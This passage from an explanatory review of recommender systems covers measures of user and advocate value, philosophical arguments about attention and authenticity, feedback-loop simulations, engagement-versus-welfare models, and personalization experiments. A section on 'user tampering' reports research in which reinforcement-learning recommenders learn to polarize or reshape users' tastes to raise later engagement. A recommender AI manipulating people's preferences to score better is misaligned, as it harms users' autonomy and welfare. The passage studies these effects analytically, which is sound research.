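The advocate's value, V, has the same form but uses the advocate's values for the items. The platform chooses the order that maximizes λU + (1 − λ)V, as far as it can predict them, where λ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much the user's interests count. Then:

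Pull = U at the platform's chosen λ ÷ U at λ = 1

Push = V at the platform's chosen λ ÷ V at λ = 0

Suppose a feed has three positions that get attention of 1, 0.63 and 0.5, and a fitness influencer wants the user to see a workout video.

| Item | Value to user | Value to influencer | Score at λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture | 10 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Workout video | 1 | 10 | 4.6 |
| Cousin's photos | 6 | 0 | 3.6 |

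With λ at 0.6, the lecture comes first, then the workout, then the photos. The user gets 10 + 0.63 + 3 = 13.63. The best order for her would put the photos second and give her 14.28, so pull is 0.95. The influencer gets 6.3 out of a possible 10, so push is 0.63. If the platform lowers λ to 0.5, the workout video moves to the top, push rises to 1 and pull falls to 0.72.

Pull and push don't always conflict. If a user likes two workout videos equally, the platform can put the influencer's first without making her worse off. Most people on social media also play both roles, since they want to see their cousin's photos and have their cousin see theirs. Better prediction can help either side, because a platform that understands a user well can find both a lecture she would love and the moment when she is most likely to buy a gym membership.

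The measure doesn't show how much anyone needs a recommender, because it compares what a platform does only with what that same platform could do. Suppose a platform that barely knows a user gives her the best feed it can, worth 10 units, so its pull is 1. A better-informed platform could give her a feed worth 20 but gives her one worth 15, so its pull is only 0.75, although she gets 50% more value from it. To test the necessity claim, researchers would have to compare the value of her feed with what she could get in the same time from search, subscriptions, editors and friends.

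Wojtowicz and colleagues also infer the values from behavior, and they acknowledge that what people pay attention to can differ sharply from what is good for them, as in addiction. A feed full of gossip could have a pull of 1 for someone who always clicks on gossip but wishes she didn't. Their definition of attentional agency mentions goals and intentions, but the formula includes these only to the extent that they affect what a person does.

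### Attention as a moral skill

Even a feed that gave a user exactly what she wanted might leave her worse at directing her own attention. This is Schuster and Lazar's main worry, and their argument for it has five steps:

1. People can allocate their attention in morally better or worse ways.
2. Doing it well is a skill, which people develop and keep through practice.
3. Recommender systems take over part of the task, so people who rely on them practice less.
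4. People also supervise an automated system less carefully when it usually works, so they miss its mistakes.
5. Relying on recommender systems is therefore likely to weaken the skill, both online and offline.

Schuster and Lazar begin with a swimmer who sees a small child struggling in shallow water. They use the example to distinguish four dimensions of attention: its object, its amount, its kind and the reasons for it. The swimmer should pay attention to the child, and enough attention that thinking about his lap time doesn't slow his response. It reflects better on him if the sight grips him than if he has to force himself to concentrate. A babysitter who watches the child only for fear of a lawsuit falls short in some way because of her reasons. Schuster and Lazar stress that anyone who saves the child does the right thing. The four dimensions are for judging the person's moral agency,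 and someone can do well on one and badly on another.

Schuster and Lazar also think that attention can matter apart from its results. A babysitter who stares at his phone all evening is negligent even if the child put herself to bed and slept soundly. Some readers will feel that there is nothing to criticize if no harm was done. Schuster and Lazar reply that such readers can still accept most of their concerns about recommenders, since poor attention often has bad results too.

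They explain why attention is a skill by comparing it to bicycle repair. A mechanic works to standards, such as that the chain shouldn't rub, and improves by trial and error until she notices worn gear teeth that a novice would miss. Similarly, a child may stare at a woman in a wheelchair, while an adult has learned to notice what she needs without treating the wheelchair as the most important thing about her. The adult learned this partly from being told "don't stare" and partly from people's irritated or grateful looks. Feeds are a poor way to learn this, because nobody looks hurt when a user scrolls past.

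In the main example, a user's friend is depressed and posts about her recent divorce. A good friend would notice. But if the user is more likely to click on a story about what a 1990s celebrity looks like now, a feed that ranks by engagement will tend to put that story first. It might show the friend's posts, but only if they happen to be engaging enough.

Suppose the system improves and always puts the friend's posts at the top. Schuster and Lazar think something could still be wrong. A user who reads the posts only because they appear would forget her friend if they stopped appearing, and friendship requires more robust concern than that. She might also be reading for the drama, and dislike this about herself. The feed would work equally well in either case, because she engages with the posts. Schuster and Lazar don't object to someone using the feed to keep up with a friend she cares about,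 since she would notice if the friend went quiet.

This is a good test of the friendship, but it doesn't show that the feed did any damage. Many people would forget their uncle's birthday without a calendar reminder, but they can still call because they love him. A prompt can draw someone's attention without supplying the reason for it. The feed is at fault only if relying on its prompts makes people less caring or less observant over time, which is a causal claim.

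### How automation could weaken the skill

Schuster and Lazar's evidence for this claim comes mostly from other kinds of automation. People who always drive automatic cars get worse at using a manual gearbox, or never learn to use one. People who follow Google Maps everywhere are more likely to get lost when their phone dies.

Bainbridge's (1983) classic account concerns industrial plants where an automatic system controls the process and a human operator monitors it. The operator has to take over when something goes wrong, but physical skills deteriorate without use, so automation takes away the practice that would make the operator good at taking over. She describes studies in which experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new level with very few actions, while inexperienced ones kept overshooting and correcting. Schuster and Lazar explain that this is one of her "ironies of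 automation", in which advanced systems still need human supervision but make people less able and less inclined to provide it. Parasuraman and Riley likewise warn that relying too much on automation can lead to failures of monitoring. For example, drivers of semi-autonomous cars stop watching the road when the car usually copes, sometimes with fatal results.

Someone who uses a feed may lose much less practice than an industrial plant operator does. The operator may go weeks without adjusting anything, but the feed user decides at every post whether to stop scrolling. She also spends much of the day with colleagues, children and strangers whom no algorithm has selected, and she has to decide how much attention to give them. But supervision is harder for her, because she can't see what the feed leaves out. The operator has gauges that show when the temperature is too high, while a user whose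 feed never shows her the divorced friend's post has no sign that anything needs correcting.

Schuster and Lazar argue that feeds could also damage the skill by giving people plenty of practice in attending badly. Posts that provoke moral emotions tend to get more engagement, so systems that rank by engagement tend to favor them, and authors have a reason to write them. People may get into the habit of responding as strongly to posts that merely insult their group as they do to subjects that deserve a strong response, such as police brutality.

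Lazar and colleagues put the general worry more cautiously. They say that relying on systems that are hard to understand and steer makes deliberate control of attention harder, and so less frequent, but doesn't eliminate it. Other philosophers have extended the argument. The abstract of a talk titled *AI, human-capacity habituation, and the deskilling problem* includes recommender systems among the tools that could weaken people's moral, epistemic, social and creative capacities. *The cognitive and moral harms of platform decay* (2025) instead treats platforms as extensions of their users' minds, which would mean that a company damages its users' thinking when it makes its platform worse. On the first argument, a really good recommender could harm people by working so well that they lose skills through lack of practice, while on the second, the danger is that it will stop working well.

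### Three objections and the replies

Schuster and Lazar concede that their evidence that recommenders cause the harm is only indirect and correlational. They blame the platforms, none of which gave independent researchers full access to run experiments when Schuster and Lazar were writing. They argue that people should qualify their judgment rather than suspend it, because it would be perverse to excuse companies on the grounds that outsiders can't prove harm that the companies have kept them from studying.

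This is a reasonable defense of investigating the problem, and perhaps of requiring companies to share data. But a lack of access doesn't make the harm more likely. Its probability still depends mostly on other evidence, and Lazar and colleagues themselves call the rigorous evidence on what recommenders cause "mixed". The missing study would randomly assign people to different feeds for several months and then test, away from the feed, how well they notice that a friend is upset. Until someone runs it, the deskilling argument is a plausible hypothesis supported by an analogy.

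The next objection is that none of this is new, because advertisers, politicians and newspapers have always competed for attention and often misdirected it. Schuster and Lazar reply that recommenders combine two powers that used to be separate. A close friend knows a person's weaknesses but can influence only a few people, and a billboard can reach a whole city only by showing everyone the same message. A recommender system can adapt to each person's weaknesses while reaching millions of people.

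That does identify something new, but it supports only half of their argument. Personalized influence on a huge scale makes it more worrying that feeds might direct people's attention to the wrong things, but it doesn't show that feeds deprive people of practice in a new way. Someone watching broadcast television in 1970 had a handful of channels and no control over what came next, so she got even less practice in choosing than a TikTok user, who can swipe at any moment. If automating choice causes deskilling, broadcast schedules should have caused it too.

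Critics might also say that the standard is too high, since hardly anyone attends to the right things in the right way for the right reasons. Schuster and Lazar answer that they don't expect perfection. A traveler trying to find her train in a foreign station may be excused for not attending well to the children who ask her for money, but she should still be able to notice what her own children need. The skill is worth having even if a person has it only in familiar settings.

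The reply answers the objection but weakens the last step of their argument, that the effects of feeds could carry over to life offline. If being good at noticing one's own children doesn't make a person good at noticing strangers, then being out of practice at choosing posts may not make her worse at noticing her children. Schuster and Lazar could respond that a more general ability carries over, such as the ability to concentrate, but that requires separate evidence from psychology. They could also settle for a narrower conclusion that is easier to defend. Many friendships now take place partly online, so a person who stops looking for her friends' posts is losing a skill in a setting where she needs it.

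They don't conclude that people should give up recommenders. They would prefer assistants built on language models that ask users what they value.

### Recommendations and the authentic self

Brown shares much of this criticism but is more hopeful about existing feeds. He writes about authenticity, or being one's real self, and he thinks a person can be more authentic in one respect than in another. He discusses two respects. Volitional alignment means acting on desires one endorses on reflection, as the unhappy lawyer would if she left to paint. Self-understanding means knowing what those desires are, or knowing oneself well enough to form good ones.

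Because Brown considers behavior such a poor guide to second-order desires, he concludes that recommenders work against volitional alignment by design. But a system that doesn't know a user's second-order desires isn't necessarily working against them, and would satisfy some of them by luck. Brown also needs to assume that the most engaging content is often content that people wish they didn't want. This is probably true of someone who keeps reading political insults and regrets it, but it is much less plausible for someone who plays songs she likes on a music app and is glad to hear more.

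The positive half of Brown's argument starts with Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realized that she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify suggested a "sapphic" playlist. Brown adds the invented case of Hao, a man in his forties who has been with his wife since his early twenties. Hao knows that he is bisexual, but this has faded into the background of his life. He starts to think about it again because his feed keeps showing him posts aimed at LGBTQ people. Brown points out that people learn about themselves from others as well as by introspection, and that a record of someone's behavior may reveal things their friends haven't seen.

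The philosopher Casey Doyle objects to people taking an algorithm's word about their own minds. His example is a health band that infers its wearer's mood from the tone of her voice. It would be odd for her to say "I'm angry, because my band has informed me so," since working out what she feels and wants is partly up to her. Brown replies that House and Hao didn't defer to the algorithm, because they used its recommendations to raise a question and then answered it themselves.

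An example with invented numbers supports this reply. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 users are bisexual, and that a service recommends sapphic playlists to 30 of them and to 95 of the other 950. A user who gets the recommendation then has a 24 percent chance of being bisexual, compared with 5 percent for users in general. In this example, the recommendation gives users good reason to wonder whether they are bisexual, but not to conclude that they are.

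Users can also be wrong about why they see something. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim who keeps getting posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She decides that she must be behaving like a conservative and starts to avoid her relatives. But the system may have used only her location, because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslim residents. Brown concludes that recommendations should come with explanations, and that "users like you watched this" is useless unless it specifies how those users are like her. He also sees a problem with giving users more control, because if House had chosen all her own playlists, she probably wouldn't have asked for the one that made her think.

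House's story shows that a recommender can prompt self-discovery, but not how often this happens. People rarely write articles about recommendations that don't fit them, so the published cases are likely to make recommendations seem more revealing than they are.

### Autonomy under outside influence

In *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023) start from a less demanding picture of the self. They distinguish descriptive autonomy, whether a person actually governs herself, from normative autonomy, her right to be treated as someone who can. A website designed to trick its visitors violates their normative autonomy even if they are too experienced to fall for it and so keep their descriptive autonomy.

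Philosophers disagree about what descriptive autonomy consists of. Some think a person governs herself when she acts on motives she recognizes as her own, which is close to Brown's volitional alignment. Others think she must be able to respond to good reasons, which is closer to Schuster and Lazar's concern. Bonicalzi and colleagues don't choose between these views, because they think ordinary self-government involves both. A person can have one without the other. For example, a man might love his feed of flat-earth videos and, having thought about it, want more of them. He acts on motives he recognizes as his own, but he may be getting steadily worse at responding to evidence.

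The bigger difference is that Bonicalzi and colleagues don't expect an autonomous person to be free from outside influence. They cite psychological research suggesting that people's choices depend on how others present the options and on many features of the situation, though they note that critics dispute some of the results. They also think it is often rational to rely on others. Someone with an hour to spare will usually do better to trust an expert than to follow the advice, popular among supporters of conspiracy theories, to do their own research. A recommender that removed unreliable sources could therefore make a busy person more autonomous. They think the threat to autonomy comes from systems that override people's preferences to serve someone else's interests, especially by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses.

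This conflicts with Schuster and Lazar's claim that leaving attention to a machine is worse even when the machine directs it well. Both sides seem right about different cases. A depressed woman wants her friend to think of her, and no system can do that on the friend's behalf. But a voter reading about a new tax mostly needs to end up well informed, and it matters much less whether she, an editor or an algorithm picked the article. So the argument about moral skill is most convincing for personal relationships and much weaker for news, music or shopping.

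Bonicalzi and colleagues are also warier than Brown about how feeds affect people's sense of who they are. A system puts a user in a category and shows her things that match it, and after many rounds she may come to see herself as a devoted fan of a genre that used to mean little to her. From the outside, this looks just like self-discovery, because in both cases someone sees a lot of recommendations and then describes herself differently. One test would be whether she still accepts the new description after learning why she got the recommendations, and after they stop.

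### What the arguments need from the evidence

Philosophers can clarify what would be good or bad about relying on recommenders, but their arguments also depend on several factual claims:

- People find much less of what matters to them when they lose personalized recommendations but keep search, subscriptions, editors and friends. The necessity claim depends on this.
- The content people engage with most is often content that they would, on reflection, prefer to see less of. Random errors in prediction wouldn't be enough for Brown's argument or for Schuster and Lazar's.
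- Recommendations change what people want and how they see themselves, and don't just reflect it.
- People who rely on feeds get less practice in directing their attention overall, including the time they spend away from screens.
- Losing this practice makes people worse at attending to what matters, and the loss extends beyond the feed.
- People check recommendations less carefully as the recommendations get better.
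- When people draw conclusions about themselves from their feeds, they are right often enough for this to help them more than it misleads them.

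## Mathematical models and simulations of feedback between system and user

If recommendations change what people want, a recommender system will base later recommendations on choices it helped to produce. Researchers call this a feedback loop. Mathematical models can show where such a loop would lead under given assumptions about people, but not whether those assumptions are true.

If a user has a 0.50 probability of clicking on videos about topic A and a 0.45 probability for topic B, a system that ranks by predicted clicks shows her only A. If each showing makes her like A slightly more and raises its click probability by 0.01, that probability reaches 0.60 after ten showings, and the gap between the topics grows from 0.05 to 0.15. The data now seem to support the system's original choice more strongly.

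Over those ten showings she will click 5.45 times on average. A user whose probability had been 0.545 all along would click just as often, so engineers can't tell from her log whether she already had this taste or the showings induced it. With a million such users, they would see the click rate climb, but the system might just have become better at picking videos about A. Occasionally showing B at random would provide data on B and would also make chance determine how often each person saw A. If people who had seen A ten times then clicked on it 60 percent of the time, and similar people who had seen it five times clicked 55 percent of the time, engineers could conclude that the extra showings caused the difference.

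### Interests that reinforce themselves

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) study what happens if recommendations keep changing a user's interests indefinitely. They represent a user's interest in an item as a number, positive if she likes it and negative if she doesn't, and call the interest degenerate if it eventually moves arbitrarily far from where it started. They prove that interest in any item the system keeps showing becomes degenerate under a mild condition: interest above some threshold must always have some chance of rising further, and interest below it must always have some chance of falling further.

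In a simplified version of their model, each time the system shows an item, the user's interest in it is multiplied by 1 + k. A positive k describes someone who gets hooked, and a negative k someone who gets bored. If a user's interest starts at 1, after ten showings it is 2.59 when k is 0.1 and 0.35 when k is −0.1. In the team's simulations, an interest of 1 means a 73 percent chance of a click, so the chance rises to 93 percent in the first case and falls to 59 percent in the second. Jiang and colleagues work out the consequences of both cases but don't measure k for any real person.

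They also simulated how different recommenders affect the speed of the drift. In each of 5,000 rounds, a system showed a user five of 100 items. Clicking an item slightly raised her interest in it and ignoring it lowered her interest by the same amount, though for some items the effect was reversed, so that clicking led to boredom. One system chose items at random, and her interests drifted slowly. Two systems learned her interests by trial and error, and a fourth was given her exact interests and always showed her top five items. With these three, both her strongest interests and the items she was shown soon narrowed to about five. Her interests drifted fastest with the system that was given them exactly.

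Random showings usually slowed the drift, but a little randomness could speed it up. The system with perfect knowledge tended to stick with the user's early favorites, and occasional random choices led it to items that hooked her faster. Random showings, the remedy in the A and B example, could therefore make the drift worse if B is the more habit-forming topic, because they would lead the system to discover that.

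The most effective remedy was to combine random showings with a steady supply of new items, so that the system never had to show the same one endlessly. An "item" in the model can also be a whole category, and the millions of new videos YouTube gets each day add no new items in that sense if they belong to existing categories.

### Convergence without any change in taste

A feedback loop can change what people consume even if their tastes stay fixed. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users who each got a fixed value from each item. In every round, each user picked one item based on how much they expected to like it and its place in the list. Second place multiplied an item's appeal by 0.57, and tenth place by 0.16. A user would therefore pick an item with an appeal of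 0.2 at the top of the list over one with an appeal of 0.9 in tenth place.

The researchers retrained each system after every round on all the choices so far. To measure how alike users had become, they paired each user with the user most similar to them according to the system, then divided the number of items both had consumed by the number at least one of them had consumed. For two people who have each watched 20 videos, the result is 5/35, or 0.14, if they have 5 videos in common, and 10/30, or 0.33, if they have 10 in common.

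Some overlap in what users choose is good, since two people who love Roman history should probably both see the best documentary about it. Chaney and colleagues therefore compared each system with an ideal one that knew everybody's true preferences. Every system except one that recommended at random made users' choices more alike than the ideal system did, with no corresponding gain in the value users got. When the researchers trained the systems only once, the extra similarity appeared briefly and then faded, which suggests that repeated retraining was responsible. Users whose choices had become most like their neighbors' also tended to get less value.

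*Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) examines popularity bias, the tendency of recommenders to suggest a few popular items often and ignore most of the rest. Suppose a site has 1,000 ratings, for films that 200 people have seen on average. The system recommends films that 250 people have seen on average, and users accept 100 of these recommendations. The average in the data rises to (1,000 × 200 + 100 × 250) / 1,100, or about 205. The system then trains on this data, so its next recommendations will be more popular still.

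The team tested this with about a million real ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site. They ran 20 rounds in which simulated users accepted some recommendations and the software added these to their profiles. With all three algorithms they tried, the average popularity of the recommended films rose, and the software recommended a smaller share of the catalog across all users. Women had provided a quarter of the ratings, and their profiles moved further from the starting point than men's did. Women's profiles also came to resemble those of the original user base, which was mostly male.

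Mansoury and colleagues stress that these are changes in users' profiles and not in their actual tastes. If a woman's profile fills up with war films, the software will treat her as a fan whether or not she enjoys them. The simulation probably exaggerates even the change in profiles, because a simulated user's chance of accepting a film depended only on its place in the list and not on whether she liked that kind of film.

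### The diversity paradox

Each person's consumption can become more varied while the population's consumption as a whole becomes less varied, which researchers call the diversity paradox. Suppose 100 people each listen only to a different local band, and a music app's recommendations lead them all to spend half their listening time on the same pop star. Each person now hears two acts instead of one, but half of all listening goes to a single star.

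Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, found this pattern in a simulation based on Amazon purchases. They studied it again in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (February 2026), using purchases by 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 users of the music service Last.fm. They simulated two years of choices with eight recommenders, retrained monthly, and varied the adoption rate, the probability that a user picks from the recommendations instead of choosing independently.

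The team measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if someone consumes every item equally often and approaches 1 if a single item accounts for nearly all consumption. At the end of the two years, users with higher adoption rates had spread their listening much more evenly across artists, and with some recommenders they had also spread their purchases slightly more evenly across products. But total demand on Amazon became more concentrated. With one algorithm, the Gini coefficient of total demand was 0.71 if nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 if everybody always did. Total demand on Last.fm changed much less.

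The new finding is that the simulated users' individual diversity fell over the months at every adoption rate. The researchers conclude that the gain in individual diversity is an illusion created by comparing adoption rates at a single date, while everyone's consumption is narrowing.

This conclusion seems too strong, because individual diversity also fell at an adoption rate of zero, where users ignored the recommendations. Something other than the recommender must explain at least that decline. One possible cause is the rule for independent choices, which drew 40 percent of a user's options from the items she already consumed most. The measure may also contribute, because it treats repeat purchases as lower diversity. A customer who has bought four products once each has a Gini coefficient of 0. If she buys one of them nine more times, it rises to 0.52, even if she always meant to buy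 coffee every month and a lamp only once.

Comparing adoption rates at the same date better isolates the effect of the recommendations, and this comparison produces the paradox. The 2026 paper gives another reason to interpret the paradox carefully. On Last.fm, one algorithm made individual listening more even mainly by redistributing plays among artists people already listened to, so a better score didn't mean they had discovered new artists. Experiments, such as those that have measured the concentration of viewing on Netflix, are needed to test whether real services concentrate demand in this way.

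### When more engagement means less welfare

A feed can also serve a user badly when her tastes never change and the company wants to make her happy. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares the company to a party host whose guest has eaten a whole bowl of potato chips. The host refills the bowl, although the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

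In one model, a user has two selves. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen, while the reflective self thinks ahead, and the reflective self's preferences count as the user's real ones. Each video is worth v on average to the reflective self while she is still interested, and she gives up W, the value of what she could have done instead. After each video, she remains interested with probability q. The impulsive self demands another video with probability p, called the content's "moreishness", and then she watches it regardless of what the reflective self wants.

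A visit therefore has two parts. She watches 1/(1 − q) videos on average while she is interested, and then p/(1 − p) more because she can't stop:

expected number of videos = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self knows these averages, and she doesn't open the app if her expected welfare is negative.

For the woman on the bus, let v be 1.5, W be 1 and q be 0.9. She wants about ten videos, and each is worth 0.5 more to her than the alternative. If the company makes its videos more moreish and changes nothing else, this happens:

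| Moreishness (p) | Videos watched | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

A company that tracks only how long a user's visits last sees steady progress until she suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness (how strongly content tempts the user to keep going) varies, the level that maximizes engagement always leaves her with zero welfare, the same as if she didn't use the app.

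The company could also have raised engagement by making videos that hold her interest for longer. If p is 0 and q rises to 0.93, she again watches about 14 videos, but her welfare is about 7 instead of 1. Her visit is equally long in both cases, so the company can't tell from its length which kind of improvement it has made.

Their main theorem covers the general case. If the most engaging content isn't the best for the user, it must either be more moreish or hold her interest longer while giving her less per item. The second possibility doesn't require weakness of will. Suppose she needs to fix a tap. One clear video worth 10 gives her a welfare of 9, while a series of five videos worth 2 each gives her only 5 and keeps her watching five times as long.

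In this model, a company that maximizes engagement gives users nearly the best result possible if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Some moreishness can also be good for users if it comes with better videos. If v equals 1.5 + p in the bus example, her welfare rises from 5 to almost 10 as p increases to about 0.68, then falls. The researchers suggest that platforms survey people after their visits to see whether longer visits leave them happier.

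The model assumes that a user's reflective self accurately predicts how her visits will go, so no one in it can be worse off on average than she would be without the app. But Kleinberg and colleagues mention experiments in which some people seemed happier after giving up social media. To explain such cases, the model would need to include people who misjudge how their visits will go, or who stay for another reason, such as having all their friends there.

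### Gaining by changing the user

If tastes can change, a system with a long-term goal can score better by changing them. In the earlier example, if each showing of topic B adds 0.02 to its click probability and each showing of topic A adds 0.01, a system that maximizes the next click starts with A, because 0.50 is more than 0.45, and then stays with it. Over 20 showings it gets an average of 11.9 clicks, while showing B every time would get 12.8. A system that maximizes total clicks over 20 showings should therefore choose B, the topic she liked less, because her interest in it is easier to increase, even if nobody has instructed the system to influence her.

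The system that looks only one click ahead also changes her taste, by making her fonder of A, but it would make the same choices if her taste were fixed. The long-term system, however, chooses B because of the change in her taste.

Reinforcement learning, a common way to train software for long-term goals, has the software try actions and adjust toward those that bring the most reward over time. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) use "user tampering" to mean that such a system manipulates people's opinions to increase later engagement. They built a small simulation of political recommendations in which posts could shift users' views. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm consistently learned to polarize the simulated users early on, because polarized users responded more reliably to posts that matched their new views.

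Kasirzadeh and Evans also explain why it would be hard to prevent this by redesigning the data the system uses. Like the readers of the vaccine post, people with identical records may hold different opinions, which affect what they click on next. Recommendations can change those opinions even though the record doesn't capture them. A system can benefit from this influence without explicitly representing what the user believes.

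A company might try to avoid the problem by rewarding only immediate results. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), shows how this can fail. The test was a simple game in which a program plays against its own previous move. If it "defects", it gains half a point now but loses a full point in the next round. A program averages −0.5 points a round if it always defects and 0 if it always cooperates. Programs trained only on immediate reward nearly always defected, as they should have.

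The researchers then added population-based training, a widely used technique that trains many copies of a program at once and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. Many programs now cooperated, giving up immediate points to improve their later position. Each copy still learned only from immediate reward, but the selection between copies favored those whose earlier moves had made later rounds easier. The equivalent in a recommender would be accepting fewer clicks now to make the user more predictable later.

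Krueger and colleagues found a similar effect in a toy news recommender, where reading about a topic always increased a user's interest in it and bored users visited less often. Population-based training made the predictions more accurate, but users' interests also shifted faster and further. The researchers point out that they had built the shifts into the simulation, so they showed only that the training method can make them larger. They also tried moving the programs between groups of users, so that no program would benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in the simple game but not in the news recommender.

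A system's accuracy can also rise when the users it predicts badly leave. If its predictions are right 90 percent of the time for half of its users and 60 percent of the time for the other half, its overall accuracy is 75 percent. If everyone in the less predictable half leaves, its accuracy rises to 90 percent, although it hasn't gotten better at predicting anyone.

Carroll and colleagues proposed in 2022 to estimate the preference shifts a recommender would cause and penalize unwanted ones. Kasirzadeh and Evans explain that this means changing the objective the system maximizes. The A and B example shows how a penalty could work. Over 20 showings, A raises the user's click probability by 0.20 and B raises it by 0.40, while B brings in 0.9 more clicks. If the objective is total clicks minus 5 times the shift, A scores 10.9 and B scores 10.8, so the system chooses A. With a penalty of 4,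 it would choose B, as it would without a penalty.

The calculation is easy only because the example specifies how her taste responds to each topic. A real company would have to estimate this from logs, which mix the tastes users already had with those the system induced. It would also have to decide which shifts to penalize. Someone whose viewing leads her to take up French and enjoy French films is probably glad of the change. Krueger and colleagues warn against designing systems to preserve people's preferences, because good arguments and evidence should be able to change them.

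### What simulations can establish

Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation as Experiment*, reproduced the simulation by Chaney and colleagues and found that one of its main conclusions depended on a single line of code, the one that paired users. Chaney's team had paired each user with the person the system considered most similar. Winecoff's team at first paired users by their true preferences, and found that two of the algorithms, including matrix factorization, made users less alike than the ideal system did.

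Both ways of pairing users are reasonable, but they measure different things. A system gives similar recommendations to users it classifies as similar, so their choices will tend to overlap even if the classification is wrong. Chaney's result is therefore best read as showing only that recommenders make users more alike than they should be when the system has grouped them together, which doesn't establish the same effect for users with similar tastes.

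Winecoff and colleagues also found that researchers use "homogenization" to mean different things. Chaney's team compared pairs of users, Jiang's team followed one user over time, and Mansoury's team both compared men with women and followed individuals. These measures can move in opposite directions. In a simulation by Aridor and colleagues that Winecoff's team discusses, each user's consumption narrowed less with recommendations than without them, but different users became more alike.

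A simulation can make reliable predictions if its builders calibrate it against the real world. Winecoff and colleagues write that in the 1950s the US Army Corps of Engineers built a working model of San Francisco Bay to test a proposed dam, and adjusted its pumps to match measurements from the bay. Builders of recommender simulations have no comparable measurements of how people's tastes respond to what they see. Some of these simulations start from real ratings or purchases, but all the choices that follow are simulated. They are closer to Thomas Schelling's model, in which a single preference about neighbors is enough to segregate a city. Such a model shows that a mechanism could produce an outcome, but not how often it does.

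Each of these results also depends on what the researchers assumed about taste. Chaney's and Kleinberg's teams held tastes fixed, so their findings apply even if recommendations never change what anyone wants. Jiang's and Krueger's teams assumed that exposure changes interests and studied how different systems affect that change. In *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization*, Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues (2026) add friends who influence one another and creators who adapt to their audiences. In their model, a system that simply matches people with content close to their opinions causes creators to form clusters. But the model also assumes that people's opinions move toward what they see.

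None of these studies shows that a deployed system has learned to score higher on its objective by changing its users' tastes. Showing this would require evidence that recommendations changed what people wanted, and that the system selected them because the change later improved its score. A company could test this by randomly assigning users to a system trained for long-term engagement or one trained for the next click, then measuring their interests outside the app. Kasirzadeh and Evans report that Facebook and other major platforms have begun to use reinforcement learning in their recommenders, so the incentive to change tastes may well exist in practice. But Krueger and colleagues note that a system can have such an incentive without learning to change tastes, for example because the effects of its recommendations are too hard to learn.

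Real platforms provide some evidence of the simpler kind of loop, which does not require the system to benefit from anyone's taste. Jiang and colleagues cite an analysis of MovieLens in which both the films the site recommended and the films people chose became less varied over time, though people's choices may also narrow without recommendations. On X, researchers have observed people continuing to follow accounts that the algorithmic feed had led them to. This has a lasting effect on what those people see, but their tastes may not have changed, since many people never get around to unfollowing anyone.

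## Experiments that weaken or improve personalization

Platforms can also test how much people rely on personalization by making recommendations worse or better for a random group of users. If people need personalized recommendations to find what matters to them, users given worse ones should find much less of it. A few companies have published such tests, and most measure how much people click, watch or buy.

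### Shopping without personal data

In the summer of 2019, the Chinese shopping company Alibaba stopped using personal data to choose the products on its home page for about half of 555,800 customers. The software still had data on which products were popular, but it ignored each customer's age, sex, past clicks and past purchases. Those customers were 75 percent less likely than the rest to click on a recommended product and spent 81 percent less through the recommendations, according to USC Marshall's *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (2023), a summary of the study by Tianshu Sun and colleagues.

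The 81 percent covers only what people bought through the home page recommendations. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search*, looked at how the same customers used the search bar. Average spending through recommendations fell from 1.363 to 0.257, a loss of 1.106 (the paper gives no currency). Spending through search rose by 0.584, which made up for 53 percent of the loss. The paper reports that purchases through search rose by 6.4 percent. If that figure refers to spending, customers were already spending about 9.1 through search, so their combined spending fell by about 5 percent, from about 10.5 to 10.0.

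Search worked well for people who already knew what they wanted. When the home page showed 91 percent fewer clothes, customers looked at 9 percent more clothes in search results. Their searches also became more specific when the home page showed fewer products of the kind that had interested them before. But the home page also showed about four times as many groceries and household goods as before, because these sell to almost everyone, and customers looked at 26 percent more of them in search. The recommendations had apparently reminded people of things they needed or given them new ideas. Reminders of needed items are useful, though customers may not benefit from every extra purchase that recommendations prompt.

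USC Marshall reports that browsing and purchases fell most among women, newer customers and people from smaller cities and towns, and that small merchants with unusual products suffered more than well-known ones. This fits the idea that personalization is most useful for obscure items. The experiment lasted only one day, so it can't show whether customers would have gotten better at searching, or whether they came back the next day for what they had missed.

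### Estimating what Netflix's algorithm adds

Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, estimated what would happen if Netflix went back to simpler recommendations. They built a statistical model of how people choose what to watch and used it to simulate the alternatives, without switching off the real system.

In the model, a subscriber chooses one title a day or watches nothing. Each title's appeal to her is:

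appeal = (user embedding · title embedding) + bonus if Netflix recommends it + chance

The model computes the match between the embeddings as matrix factorization does, except that it recomputes the user's embedding from everything she has watched so far. The bonus depends on the title and on whether it appears in the large banner, among the top 25 titles on the home page or among the top 100. The team fitted the model to 35 days of viewing by about 2 million American subscribers, who could choose from roughly 7,000 titles.

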